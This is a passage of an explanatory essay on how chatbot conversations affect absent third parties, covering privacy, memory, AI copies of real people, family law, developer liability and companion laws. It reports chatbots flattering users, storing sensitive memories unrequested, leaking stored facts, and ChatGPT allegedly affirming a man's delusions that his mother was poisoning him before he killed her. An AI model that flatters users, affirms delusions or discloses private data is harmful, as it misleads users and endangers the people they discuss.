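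Users may also guard other people's details less carefully than their own. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), a student drafting an email said they were more wary of entering their own contact details than someone else's. Chatbots may not make up for this. Hussain and colleagues gave eight open models scenarios in which sharing something would expose several people. Six models scored above 90% when asked whether the information belonged to more than one person, but this is weak evidence of understanding because the right answer was always yes. Seven scored below 74% when asked who else the information concerned.

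### Where the information goes

OpenAI keeps Colin's conversation until he deletes it. In its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which also covers Britain, the company promises to remove deleted conversations within 30 days. It makes exceptions for security and legal reasons, and for text it has already de-identified and separated from the account to improve its models.

ChatGPT may also save the medication as a memory, a note it can use in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from donated ChatGPT data and found no user request to save anything in 96% of cases. About 7% of the memories contained especially sensitive data, most often about health, although OpenAI's guidance was that ChatGPT shouldn't save such details unless asked.

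*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found almost the same share of unrequested memories, 95%, in a larger sample. It also classed 41% of memories as containing health information, but this seems too broad because most of those entries were details such as age or occupation. The model that sorted the memories rated 82% of all of them as posing no privacy risk. Neither study counted memories about people other than the user, and both predate OpenAI's "dreaming" system, which builds memory in the background from many conversations.

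A private fact is more likely to come out if a chatbot remembers it. If one of the children uses Colin's account for homework, ChatGPT might bring up Ruth's medication. Chen and colleagues describe studies in which shared accounts and voice assistants exposed one person's disclosures to another. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini, found that the chatbot wrote emails containing stored facts that the user hadn't supplied for the task, including the names of family members. It disclosed 71% of the stored facts at least once. The researchers meant to demonstrate that such leaks can happen, and the audit doesn't show how often they do.

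OpenAI may also train its models on Colin's chats if he leaves that setting on. A future model is unlikely to reproduce a detail he mentioned once, but he can't easily withdraw it after training. On some plans, OpenAI also uses past chats to choose advertisements. It asks users in Europe for consent first, while its *US privacy policy* (2026) makes this use subject to the user's settings, so Colin makes the choice either way.

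People may also read the conversation. OpenAI gives a limited number of authorised staff access to content and may send selected portions to contractors for labelling and safety work. A contractor who reads about a user's wife, such as Ruth, probably won't know who she is, but she may still mind being read about.

OpenAI also discloses data when the law requires it. A spouse may seek chat logs in a divorce, but courts can also order disclosure in cases unrelated to the family. In 2025, an American court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted, and later to hand over 20 million chats without identifying details. Removing those details protects people only partially. Even after Zaman and Garimella had excluded messages in which users described themselves, a language model could usually infer a user's country and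 often their gender. They didn't test what it could infer about relatives, but a friend of Ruth's might recognise the quarrel without seeing her name.

Anthropic told users in August 2025 that it would keep their chats for up to five years if they let it train on them. Google warned Gemini users that it could keep chats seen by human reviewers for up to three years, even if the users deleted them. Meta began using conversations with its AI to choose advertisements in December 2025, though not at first in the EU or Britain.

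Smaller services can be harder to check. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) compares the privacy policies of 20 chatbot services with the data they sent to outside companies. Three of them (ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark) sent readable conversation text to Microsoft Clarity, an analytics service that their policies didn't mention.

### A friend, a diary or a therapist

Colin could instead have told Martin about the medication, written it in a diary or raised it with a therapist.

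| Colin's confidant | Duty to keep it private | How long the record lasts | Who can search it | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin, in person | Depends on what they agreed | As long as Martin remembers | Nobody | None |
| Paper diary | None | Until Colin destroys it | Anyone who finds it | None |
| Therapist | Professional duty, with exceptions such as serious danger | Notes may last for years | The therapist, sometimes a court | Colin pays for the session |
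| ChatGPT | OpenAI's policies and data-protection law | Until Colin deletes it, sometimes longer | Colin, authorised staff, sometimes a court | Possible training and advertising |

Martin is the most likely of the four to embarrass Ruth, because he knows her and might treat her differently or tell his wife. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) similarly found that users of AI partners worried most often that their chats would reach other people, especially friends, relatives or colleagues. Using ChatGPT is less likely to start gossip, but it leaves a detailed written record with a company that has its own uses for it. Respondents to the survey in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) rated chatbot data as more sensitive than the contents of emails, but less sensitive than phone calls or text messages.

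A therapist offers the best protection, but it would be odd to forbid Colin to tell a chatbot what he may tell a therapist. A promise to tell nobody would rule out both, and perhaps even the diary. Without such a promise, he should still consider which details the chatbot needs. He could get much the same advice about the quarrel by writing that his wife has been unwell, so he has little reason to name the drug unless its side effects matter.

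### What data-protection law gives Ruth

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British equivalent protect people whose data an organisation handles, including those who aren't its customers. Neither law covers an individual's purely personal or household activity. Colin's late-night complaint almost certainly falls under this exemption, as a letter to his brother would, so Ruth has no data-protection claim against him. He could lose the exemption by publishing the conversation. In the Lindqvist case of 2003, the European Court of Justice refused to apply an earlier version of the exemption to a Swedish church worker who had written about her colleagues on a public website and mentioned that one had injured a foot.

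The exemption doesn't cover the company that supplies the chatbot. In principle, Ruth can ask OpenAI to show her the data it holds about her, correct it, delete it or stop using it. OpenAI's legal grounds for holding the data are less clear for Ruth than for Colin, because it justifies using prompts to produce replies mainly by its contract with the user, and Ruth has no contract. It can rely on its legitimate interests instead, but European law requires a further justification for health data. OpenAI's published list of legal grounds has no separate entry for people whom users discuss, so it is uncertain how a court would treat the information about the medication.

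In practice, Ruth can't ask OpenAI to delete a conversation she doesn't know about. The GDPR normally requires an organisation that gets a person's data from someone else to tell that person, but it makes an exception where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. To tell Ruth, OpenAI would have to work out who Colin's wife is and find her address, which would intrude on both of them.

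If she asked OpenAI anyway for everything it held about her, the company would have to search other people's private chats for a common first name or the words "my wife", then work out which results were about her. If it succeeded, its answer would reveal what Colin had said in confidence. A controlling husband could make the same request to find out whether his wife had asked a chatbot how to leave him. The GDPR lets companies withhold copies that would harm other people's rights, and they clearly should in such a case.

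Deletion should be easier when a company holds a clear identifier, such as a phone number. If Colin connects his phone's address book to ChatGPT, OpenAI uploads the details of people who don't use its services, and Ruth could ask the company to remove her number. She would do better to ask Colin to remove what he told ChatGPT about the medication. He would need to delete both the conversation and any saved memory of it, because OpenAI lets users delete the two separately.

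### Companions modelled on real people

A user can also copy the way someone talks. *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes chatbots that imitate a particular person, based on material such as text messages, letters and voice recordings. Companies offer copies of dead and living people.

Suppose Martin builds an AI companion from five years of messages that Priya, a former girlfriend, sent him, and talks to it every evening. If he had a partner, she might feel betrayed, but Priya has a separate complaint. Martin is free to reread her messages and imagine what she would say now, but the companion writes new messages in her style, perhaps forgiving him or agreeing to sex. To build it, he also gave a company thousands of messages that she had meant only for him.

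He should have asked her first, especially if he uploaded her private messages or let other people talk to an AI copy of her. The objection that nobody needs permission for a daydream is persuasive if he gave a character only her first name and sense of humour.

The copy may also misrepresent Priya. Voinea and colleagues point out that a copy of a grandfather based on conversations with his grandchild would differ from one based on conversations with his drinking companions. Martin's copy would reflect how Priya was with him, possibly during the worst months of her life.

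The dead can't give consent, although some people record their memories in advance so that a company can make a digital copy of them. The GDPR doesn't protect dead people's personal data, but it lets EU countries make their own rules. Relatives and friends may disagree about what the person would have wanted. After Roman Mazurenko died in Moscow in 2015, his friend Eugenia Kuyda, who later founded Replika, built a chatbot from messages that she and others had received from him. Casey Newton reported for The Verge in 2016 that Mazurenko's mother was grateful for the chatbot, but his father had reservations and some of his friends refused to use it.

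Strangers can also make chatbots that copy real people. In 2024 an automatic alert led an American father, Drew Crecente, to a Character.AI chatbot with the name and school photograph of his daughter, whom a former boyfriend had murdered in 2006. Nobody had asked his permission, and he might never have known about the chatbot without the alert. The Washington Post reported that the company removed it after he complained.

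Voinea and colleagues argue that an AI copy of someone who has died could help a bereaved person hold on to values the two shared, or could stop them from adjusting to the loss. Their argument concerns the user, but other mourners have interests too. A widow who talks to a copy of her husband in private affects her sons little, and it would be harsh to give them a veto. They would have good reason to object if she put it on a speaker at dinner or asked it in front of them which son their father had preferred. If her husband had said he didn't want to be copied, she should respect that even in private. If she wants to use the family's group chat to make the copy, she should ask her sons first, because they wrote many of the messages.

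## What the law offers spouses, children and relatives

If Ruth discovered that Colin was having a romance with a chatbot, she might want more than to have his messages about her deleted. She could seek a remedy from Colin, usually through a divorce, or from the chatbot's developer. Family courts can apply existing rules to much of what an unfaithful or neglectful spouse does with a chatbot. It is far less clear what a developer owes to someone who never used its product.

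### Whether an AI romance is a ground for divorce

In a no-fault divorce, neither spouse has to prove that the other misbehaved. This has been the only kind of divorce in England and Wales since April 2022. One spouse states that the marriage has broken down irretrievably, and the court accepts the statement. Someone could therefore divorce a spouse over their use of a chatbot, or for any other reason, without telling the court why. Every American state also offers no-fault divorce.

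As an alternative to no-fault divorce, many American states let a spouse seek a divorce by proving a fault such as adultery, cruelty or desertion, which can sometimes shorten the wait or affect the financial settlement. An AI romance doesn't fit the definition of adultery well, because statutes usually require a sexual act with another human. New York's divorce law, for example, requires intercourse or a similar act with "a person other than the plaintiff". A husband who only exchanged sexual messages with a colleague wouldn't meet that definition either. Cruelty may fit better, since it concerns how one spouse treated the other. A wife whose husband compared her with his AI girlfriend every night could base her claim on the comparisons, and the judge wouldn't need to decide what the AI is.

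Adultery is still a felony in Michigan, Wisconsin and Oklahoma, according to Landymore's *People Are Starting to Get Divorced Because of Affairs With AI*, Futurism's summary of WIRED reporting. The maximum penalties reach five years in prison or a $10,000 fine. But Michigan's statute defines the crime as intercourse between two persons, which rules out a chatbot, and prosecutions are very rare even for affairs between people.

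Rebecca Palmer, a divorce lawyer, told WIRED that her firm had worked with people who had divorced, or wanted to, because a partner had cheated on them with AI. In one ongoing case, the accused spouse had spent money on a chatbot and given it bank details and social security numbers. Another lawyer, Elizabeth Yang, predicted a surge in divorces as chatbots improve. These are lawyers' impressions of their own practice, and court judgments may not record why a client left.

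Landymore thinks Yang's prediction is already coming true, because the British service Divorce-Online says emotional attachment to chatbots has become a more common factor in divorces. People divorcing in England no longer give the court a reason, so the company's claim is presumably based on what its customers told it. Those accounts can't show that chatbots are ending marriages that would otherwise have survived.

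### Money spent on a companion

An AI romance may matter more when a couple divide their property. Many American courts can compensate a spouse for dissipation, also called marital waste. In 1990, the Illinois Supreme Court defined dissipation as using marital property for one spouse's sole benefit, for a purpose unrelated to the marriage, while the marriage is breaking down irreconcilably. Money spent on a companion app could qualify, as gambling losses can, because the definition doesn't require a human lover.

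Suppose a husband in Illinois spends $300 a month on an AI companion for two years, a total of $7,200, and the marriage is breaking down only during the last ten months. At most $3,000, the amount he spent in those months, would count as dissipation. If the court were dividing everything equally, his wife would get a credit of $1,500. With an ordinary subscription of $20 a month, she would get $100, which is less than her lawyer would charge to raise the matter.

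English courts are more reluctant to make such adjustments. In a 2015 case, a judge refused to add back money that a wealthy husband had spent on cocaine and prostitutes, reasoning that a spouse has to take the other as he or she is. Ruth would have little chance of recovering the cost of Colin's subscription, but she would have a stronger case if he had given most of their savings to a chatbot's operator.

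### Chat logs as evidence

Spouses in a contested divorce usually have to hand over relevant documents, which can include conversations with a chatbot. The messages might show what a spouse spent or hid, or how they talked about the children. A court could treat them as the spouse's own statements, much like emails to a friend. If the spouse deleted them after the case began, a judge might assume that the messages would have hurt that spouse's case.

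Conversations with a chatbot don't have the legal protection that conversations with a lawyer or therapist can have. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York held that lawyer-client privilege didn't cover a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude. That was a criminal case, but divorcing spouses who test their arguments on a chatbot face a similar risk.

The chatbot's replies are much weaker evidence about the absent spouse. If ChatGPT called Ruth's outburst emotionally harmful, a judge would learn that Colin had described it in a way that drew this reply, but almost nothing about whether his description was fair.

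How a spouse gets the logs also matters. The Korean wife who looked through her husband's phone while he slept may have found convincing evidence, but secretly opening someone's device can break privacy or computer-misuse laws. In the 2010 English case *Tchenguiz v Imerman*, a wife's relatives had copied her husband's files from a shared computer system. The Court of Appeal ordered the copies returned and said that suspecting hidden assets did not entitle a spouse to take the other's files without permission. Ruth would be safer asking her lawyer to request the records.

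### Custody

Courts in England and America decide where children should live based on the children's welfare, not on which spouse behaved better. Palmer told WIRED it was "conceivable and likely" that a judge would question the judgement of a parent who had intimate conversations with a chatbot. She thought it would also raise doubts about how that parent spent time with the child. Both points are predictions, and the second is stronger because a romance that takes place after bedtime may not affect the child at all.

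Judges have sometimes punished parents for their private lives. In 1979 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a decision to take three girls from their divorced mother because her boyfriend had moved in, although there was no sign that the girls had suffered. Courts now usually want evidence that a parent's conduct affects the child. If they apply this approach to chatbots, Colin's half hour should count for very little. They would be more concerned about a father who left a toddler unattended while he typed, or told his daughter to keep his AI girlfriend secret from her mother.

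A parent's delusions are more serious, whether or not a chatbot contributed to them. A judge would need to know whether the parent could look after a child safely and was accepting treatment. Chat logs could help show this, but they could also mislead. An exhausted mother who had typed "I can't bear them tonight" might have used the chatbot to calm down before going back to her children.

### Prenuptial clauses and claims against a lover

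As Kim reported, some couples want a prenuptial agreement to treat an AI relationship as infidelity. Whether a court would enforce such a clause depends on the place. In 2002 a California appeal court refused to enforce an agreement requiring a husband to pay $50,000 if he was unfaithful, because it conflicted with the state's no-fault policy. In 2023 Maryland's highest court upheld a $7 million payment for adultery. Neither case involved AI, but courts would presumably differ in the same way over a similar clause that covered chatbots.

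They would also have to define what they meant. A ban on "emotional relationships with AI" might cover Colin's conversations about his father, while a ban on "romance with an AI companion app" would not cover a husband's romance on ChatGPT. A clause about specific conduct, such as sexual messages or spending above a set sum, would be easier to apply. But proving a breach would probably involve reading the chats in court, and some couples might rather lose the money than allow that.

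South Korea abolished the crime of adultery in 2015, but a betrayed spouse can still claim damages from a third party who knowingly interfered with the marriage, unless the marriage had already broken down. The wife whose forum post Kim describes complained that she couldn't even bring this claim against "Jeongmin", the character her husband had created in Gemini. She was right, because a chatbot is not a legal person and has no money to pay her.

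A wife in Korea whose husband declares his love to a Google chatbot might have a claim against him. Korean law lists an "unchaste act" as a ground for divorce, and courts interpret this more broadly than sexual intercourse. A judge would have to decide whether declarations of love to software qualify. Suing Google as the lover would be much harder, since providing a chatbot to the public is not the same as knowingly having an affair with her husband.

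A few American states have a related claim called alienation of affection. The plaintiff must show that there was love in the marriage and that the defendant's wrongful conduct destroyed it. The defendant need not have slept with the spouse, and people have sued their parents-in-law. North Carolina, the state best known for these suits, allows them only against a natural person, so a plaintiff there can't use one to sue the company that makes a seductive chatbot.

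### What a claim against a developer requires

Most claims against developers rely on negligence or product liability. To prove negligence, a plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, and that this failure caused an injury the law compensates. Courts ask whether a reasonable company could have foreseen that general kind of harm. Foreseeability alone may not be enough, because people usually have no duty to stop someone else from hurting a third person.

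A company is in a weaker position if its own conduct increased the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road, and the driver died. The California Supreme Court upheld damages for the driver's widow and children, although he had taken no part in the contest. Relatives of people harmed by chatbot users could argue that the developer likewise increased the danger. A developer could reply that the station invited every listener to join a race, whereas the chatbot was answering one disturbed man's questions.

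Under strict product liability, a plaintiff can sue over a defective product without proving that the company was careless. In California, a design is defective if it fails to perform as safely as ordinary consumers would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. A plaintiff can also argue that the company failed to warn of a danger. California extended strict liability to protect bystanders in a 1969 case about a car with a faulty drive shaft, reasoning that they have even less chance than buyers to inspect a product. A non-user therefore isn't excluded merely because someone else opened the account.

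Developers argue that a chatbot is not a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from the University of Minnesota's law journals, notes that courts have typically treated software as a service. But in May 2025, a federal judge let product liability claims go forward in a lawsuit against Character.AI, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy over his suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not the ideas it expressed. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial.

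Whose loss a court will compensate depends on the type of claim. In a wrongful death claim, close relatives seek damages for what they lost when someone died, including money and companionship. A survival claim belongs to the dead person's estate and covers what that person could have sued for. Loss of consortium is a spouse's claim for the affection, company and sexual relationship lost because a defendant injured the other spouse. England abolished this claim in 1982, but American states generally keep it.

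None of these would help Ruth if Colin were simply happier talking to a chatbot, because she would first have to prove that the company had wrongfully injured him. If a defective chatbot had made him psychotic, an American court might compensate her for losing his companionship. She would have no claim if he stayed well and preferred the chatbot, even if she lost just as much of his companionship.

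### The killing of Suzanne Adams

Suzanne Adams, 83, lived in Greenwich, Connecticut, with her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker. In August 2025 he beat and strangled her and then killed himself. He had spent months talking to ChatGPT. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, describe videos in which he scrolled through the conversations. ChatGPT told him he wasn't mentally ill, and affirmed his beliefs that his mother was monitoring him and had tried to poison him through his car's vents.

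Adams's estate sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft in San Francisco in December 2025. According to Collins and colleagues, it was the first suit to connect a chatbot with a homicide rather than a suicide. The estate wants damages and an order requiring safeguards in ChatGPT. Its lawyers stress that Adams never used ChatGPT and didn't know it was telling her son that she was a threat. She had no chance to protect herself, whereas a user can at least stop reading or ask for help.

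The publicly available chats don't include any discussion of the man killing his mother, and the estate says OpenAI refused to provide the full history. If the missing chats contain a plan to kill her, it will be much easier to argue that OpenAI should have acted. If they don't, the estate will have to show that endorsing his paranoia about her made violence foreseeable even without a threat.

Causation will also be hard to prove. Hagens Berman, the law firm representing Soelberg's own estate in a separate suit, writes that his mental health had been declining since 2018, with heavy drinking and suicidal behaviour. OpenAI could use this history to argue that he might have killed his mother anyway, while his estate treats it as the reason ChatGPT was so dangerous to him. The clinical evidence on AI-associated delusions doesn't settle which side is right in a particular case, so a jury would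 have to decide from his chats and medical history.

OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it was improving how ChatGPT responds to distress, but its first statement didn't address the merits. In the wider San Francisco litigation, it argues that product liability law doesn't cover ChatGPT because it is a service. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a judge agreed in February 2026 to coordinate 12 suits against the company. The Adams case appears in San Francisco Superior Court's order on the petition (2026). By 1 December, 33 coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

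Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI in federal court, and in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused the company's request to dismiss the suit or make it wait for the state case. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that the cases raise different questions: whether the chatbot encouraged harm to others in a way that caused Adams's death, and whether it encouraged self-harm that caused her son's. He also said OpenAI may have known more about one of these risks than the other. The Adams estate can't rely only on evidence that the company knew flattery was bad for vulnerable users. It may also need evidence that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that such users might attack the people around them.

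Hagens Berman correctly lists the April order as a denial of a motion to dismiss, but Seeborg decided only that the federal case need not wait. The rulings reported so far in the two suits concern where and when the cases will proceed, not whether OpenAI owed Adams a duty.

### A former girlfriend who warned OpenAI

A woman suing under the name Jane Doe has a different advantage, because she says she warned OpenAI about the danger. In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint filed in April, her lawyers at Edelson PC allege that her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, came to believe after months of using ChatGPT that he had cured sleep apnoea and that powerful people were after him. When she urged him to see a professional, he answered that ChatGPT had rated him "a level 10 in sanity".

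He then used it to produce dozens of reports on her character. One gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%, and others described her efforts to get him help as abuse. He sent the reports to her family, friends and clients. The reports were one-sided, like the advice Colin might read to Ruth at breakfast, but a stalker was producing them on a far larger scale.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated system closed his account in August 2025 for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons", and a human reviewer restored it. Doe reported him to OpenAI on 13 November. OpenAI replied the next day that her report was extremely serious, but she heard nothing more. He threatened her life, and police arrested him in January on charges that included communicating bomb threats. Doe hadn't seen his chat logs when she sued, and based these allegations mostly on what he had sent her.

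Her lawyers' first claim is negligent entrustment, which resembles a claim against someone who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk. They argue that OpenAI restored a dangerous man's account and let him keep it after she complained. This claim avoids some of the difficulty of proving that the chatbot's design was defective, because it concerns decisions that employees made about one person.

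After a court ordered the man's release from custody, Doe asked for an emergency order to keep him off ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge kept the account blocked and told OpenAI to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs. OpenAI said it had suspended him on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with her report in November, unless "the situation" meant his release. The order gave a non-user protection within days, but it didn't decide whether OpenAI is liable for what had already happened.

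Most other suits by relatives concern a user who died. Kate Fox of Oregon sued OpenAI in November 2025 over the suicide of her husband, Joe Ceccanti, who she says had developed a delusional attachment to ChatGPT. Parents have brought several more. A spouse in Fox's position sues for her own loss, but she must still prove that the company wronged her husband.

### The therapist's duty to protect

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or ought to conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. The case began in 1969, when Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained Poddar and let him go, and he killed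 Tarasoff without anyone having warned her or her family.

Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that impose such a duty and 17 that permit but don't require therapists to disclose a threat. She argues for a narrow duty on AI companies that applies when their systems flag a conversation as dangerous. Staff could then restrict the account or alert the police or an emergency contact. Doe's case is the most similar to *Tarasoff* because she had identified herself as the target. Adams's case is less similar because the public chats name her as an enemy but contain no plan to kill her.

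Therapists predict violence poorly, even though they meet their patients in person and have perhaps a few dozen of them. An AI company would have to predict it for hundreds of millions of people from text alone. Suppose 10 of every million users will attack somebody they have mentioned, and a detection system catches 9 of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It would produce about 1,000 false alarms and 9 correct ones, so fewer than 1% of its warnings would be right. Human reviewers could remove many of the false alarms, but only by reading a great many private conversations.

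Warnings can also endanger the user. A woman who types that she could kill her violent husband may only be expressing despair. If the company treated him as the identifiable victim and warned him, it could put her life at risk. Lior points out that AI companies have weaker duties of confidentiality than therapists, which makes disclosure legally easier. But the woman needs secrecy just as much as if she had confided in a therapist.

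The comparison with *Tarasoff* also makes AI companies look more passive than the plaintiffs say they were. Poddar's therapist didn't encourage him to kill anyone, whereas Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT helped turn her son against her. A court that accepted that allegation could find a duty in the ordinary rule against creating unreasonable danger, without extending *Tarasoff*.

The mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shows how hard it can be to identify a victim in advance. OpenAI suspended Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 but didn't tell the police, because the chats didn't meet its threshold of an immediate risk of serious harm. She opened a second account. In February 2026, aged 18, she killed two relatives at home and six people at a school before killing herself. The families of seven victims sued in April. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead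 of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports 30 further complaints in September from people who were at the school.

OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss these suits so that courts in British Columbia can hear them. It argues that the case involves local policing, mental health care and gun rules, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a Florida suit over a different shooting, the company argues it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn. If courts accept that argument, a relative would need evidence as direct as Doe's report before the company had to act.

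Lior acknowledges that a duty based on knowledge could tempt companies to stop monitoring, though she expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defense. Requiring companies to review credible reports from a named victim might help relatives more than requiring them to search everyone's chats for danger. That rule would have covered Doe but not Adams, who didn't know there was anything to report.

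### Companion laws

Legislators have begun to regulate AI companions directly, mainly to protect users.

| Measure | Main purpose | Who enforces it | What a non-user could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's companion chatbot law | Prevent suicide and protect minors | People injured by a violation | Sue, if breaking the law caused the injury |
| New York's AI companion law | Detect suicidal users and remind users that they are talking to AI | The state's attorney general | Complain to the attorney general |
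| China's rules on humanlike AI | Limit dependence and protect minors | Government regulators | Complain, or receive an alert as a guardian or emergency contact |
| Ohio's bill on AI marriage | Deny AI systems legal personhood and marriage | Officials and courts | Nothing about a spouse's AI use |

California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. They must also provide extra protections for users they know are minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. The law defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do, so it may cover a general assistant that sustains a relationship with its user. The right to sue belongs to "a person who suffers injury in fact", not only to a user. A widow could therefore argue that her husband died because the company had no suicide procedure.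 Ruth couldn't use the law to complain that Colin had stopped confiding in her, because it doesn't require operators to protect the time users spend with their spouses.

Another California law, also in force since January 2026, may be more useful to people attacked by a chatbot user. It prevents companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create a new claim, and companies can still dispute duty and causation.

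New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires companion systems to respond to possible suicide or self-harm. An earlier bill would also have required them to respond to possible physical or financial harm to other people. That version would have come closer to protecting someone like Adams, although a chatbot could only have responded to signs that her son gave it.

China has gone furthest towards protecting relationships themselves. Draft rules of December 2025 would have forbidden humanlike AI services that damage people's social relationships, and required providers to contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user threatened suicide. By July 2026, Kim reported, China was prohibiting chatbots from encouraging emotional dependence and from offering "virtual lovers" to minors. A wife might benefit if her husband's AI companion did less to make him depend on it. But regulators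 enforce such rules, and they may have priorities other than her marriage, such as the falling birth rate that Kim mentions.

The Ohio bill would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" and stop people from marrying them. This would do little for a betrayed spouse, because Ohio already bars married people from marrying anyone else. The bill might reassure relatives who fear that a chatbot could inherit a widower's house as his wife, but it wouldn't stop him from spending his money on a chatbot subscription.

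## Whether AI systems should weigh the interests of people outside the conversation

In most cases the law gives Ruth no claim against OpenAI over what ChatGPT tells Colin, but the company could still choose to train ChatGPT with her in mind. The argument that it should has four premises:

1. The interests of people like Ruth matter morally.
2. What a chatbot tells its users foreseeably affects these people.
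3. They can't protect themselves by refusing consent or taking their custom elsewhere.
4. Developers can reduce the harm at an acceptable cost to users.

The conclusion is that a chatbot's alignment target should take account of people like Ruth. There is a similar case for making a factory filter its smoke, because the neighbours breathe the smoke although they buy nothing from the factory, and a filter costs less than their illnesses. Economists call a cost or benefit to someone outside a transaction an externality. The comparison is imperfect because smoke does the neighbours no good, whereas half an hour with ChatGPT may leave Colin in a better temper with Ruth.

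### How much the conclusion asks for

On the least demanding view, a chatbot shouldn't help Colin wrong Ruth. For example, it would refuse to make a false bank statement hiding the £2,000 he had spent.

A stronger reading is that a chatbot shouldn't damage Colin's relationship with Ruth if another reply would serve him about as well. On the strongest reading, the chatbot gives weight to Ruth's welfare, so it would sometimes give Colin a slightly worse answer because that answer was much better for her.

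Suppose Ruth's mother wants to stay for a week, and Colin asks ChatGPT how to get out of hosting her. The table gives invented scores for three possible replies.

| Reply | Value to Colin | Effect on Ruth | Total if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps him refuse and calls Ruth unreasonable | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Helps him refuse kindly | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Talks him into accepting the visit | 4 | +3 | 7 |

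A chatbot that only avoided needless damage would help Colin refuse his mother-in-law's visit kindly, which does him no harm, while one that counted both spouses equally would persuade him to agree to it. The two replies tie, at 5.5 each, if a point for Ruth counts half as much as a point for Colin. Colin could fairly complain that he had asked for help and the chatbot argued for his wife's interests instead. The chatbot would also be guessing Ruth's scores, since she may dread her mother's visits too.

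### Whether Ruth has a claim to Colin's attention

Most people would agree that Ruth's interests matter, but they may not think she has any right to Colin's half hour. If he spent it singing in a choir or playing golf, the choir or golf club wouldn't owe her anything. If Colin doesn't owe her the time, it is hard to see how OpenAI could.

One reply is that an interest can count without being a right. Someone may be entitled to drill into a wall at seven in the morning, but if ten would suit them just as well, they should wait for the neighbours' sake. This supports a duty to avoid needless damage. Many of Ruth's possible complaints also have nothing to do with attention. She might object, for example, that the AI told her partner she was emotionally harmful, which a golf club would not do.

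The reply fails if Colin simply enjoys talking to ChatGPT more than talking to Ruth, and ChatGPT has done nothing to turn him against her. She may be sad, but a company shouldn't limit an adult's conversations to give his wife more of his time. Her children have a stronger claim because parents do owe their children attention and care.

### Who is responsible for what Colin does

ChatGPT produces text, and Colin decides whether to read it aloud at breakfast. We don't usually blame a bookseller if a customer reads *A Doll's House* and leaves her husband. OpenAI takes a similar view of some misuse in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how it wants its models to behave. Under the spec, ChatGPT should tell a shopkeeper about common shoplifting methods, although a thief could ask the same question. OpenAI classes the thief's use of the answer as human misuse, which it handles through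 its usage policies.

But two people can be responsible for the same act. Someone who encourages a furious friend to send a message shares the blame for it. Also, unlike a bookseller, a developer chooses how its product will respond to millions of quarrels. If 10 million users described a quarrel in a given week, and flattery led one in a hundred of them to skip an apology they would otherwise have made, 100,000 people would go without one. The developer could foresee that some people would be affected without knowing which ones.

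Those figures are invented, and the premise is only as strong as the evidence for real effects. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues provide better evidence that disagreeing with a user can help an absent person than that ordinary flattery harms them. The developer is also less responsible when users distort what the AI told them.

### Whether Ruth can look after herself

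Ruth can talk to Colin. He presumably cares about her, so his choices as a customer may already reflect her interests. That gives a company that wants his money a reason to offer a chatbot that is good for his marriage. She may have her own ChatGPT account, but closing it would not affect his.

This works best when Colin can tell which chatbot is good for his marriage. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that many people prefer a sycophantic chatbot when they can choose, so competition for users may reward flattery. A wife also can't negotiate over her husband's chatbot use if she doesn't know about it.

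If Ruth does know about the chatbot, and Colin listens when she objects, a developer has much less reason to step in. The couple can settle the matter better than a company that has never met them, and a chatbot that kept raising the subject might make that harder.

### What it would cost users

It seems that a less flattering chatbot could give people like Ruth some protection without giving users less useful advice. Anthropic's tests of newer Claude models suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy.

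But people who have just had a dreadful evening may want comfort, and a question about how the evening looked to their spouse can feel like an accusation. If they stopped confiding in the chatbot, some would have nobody left to tell.

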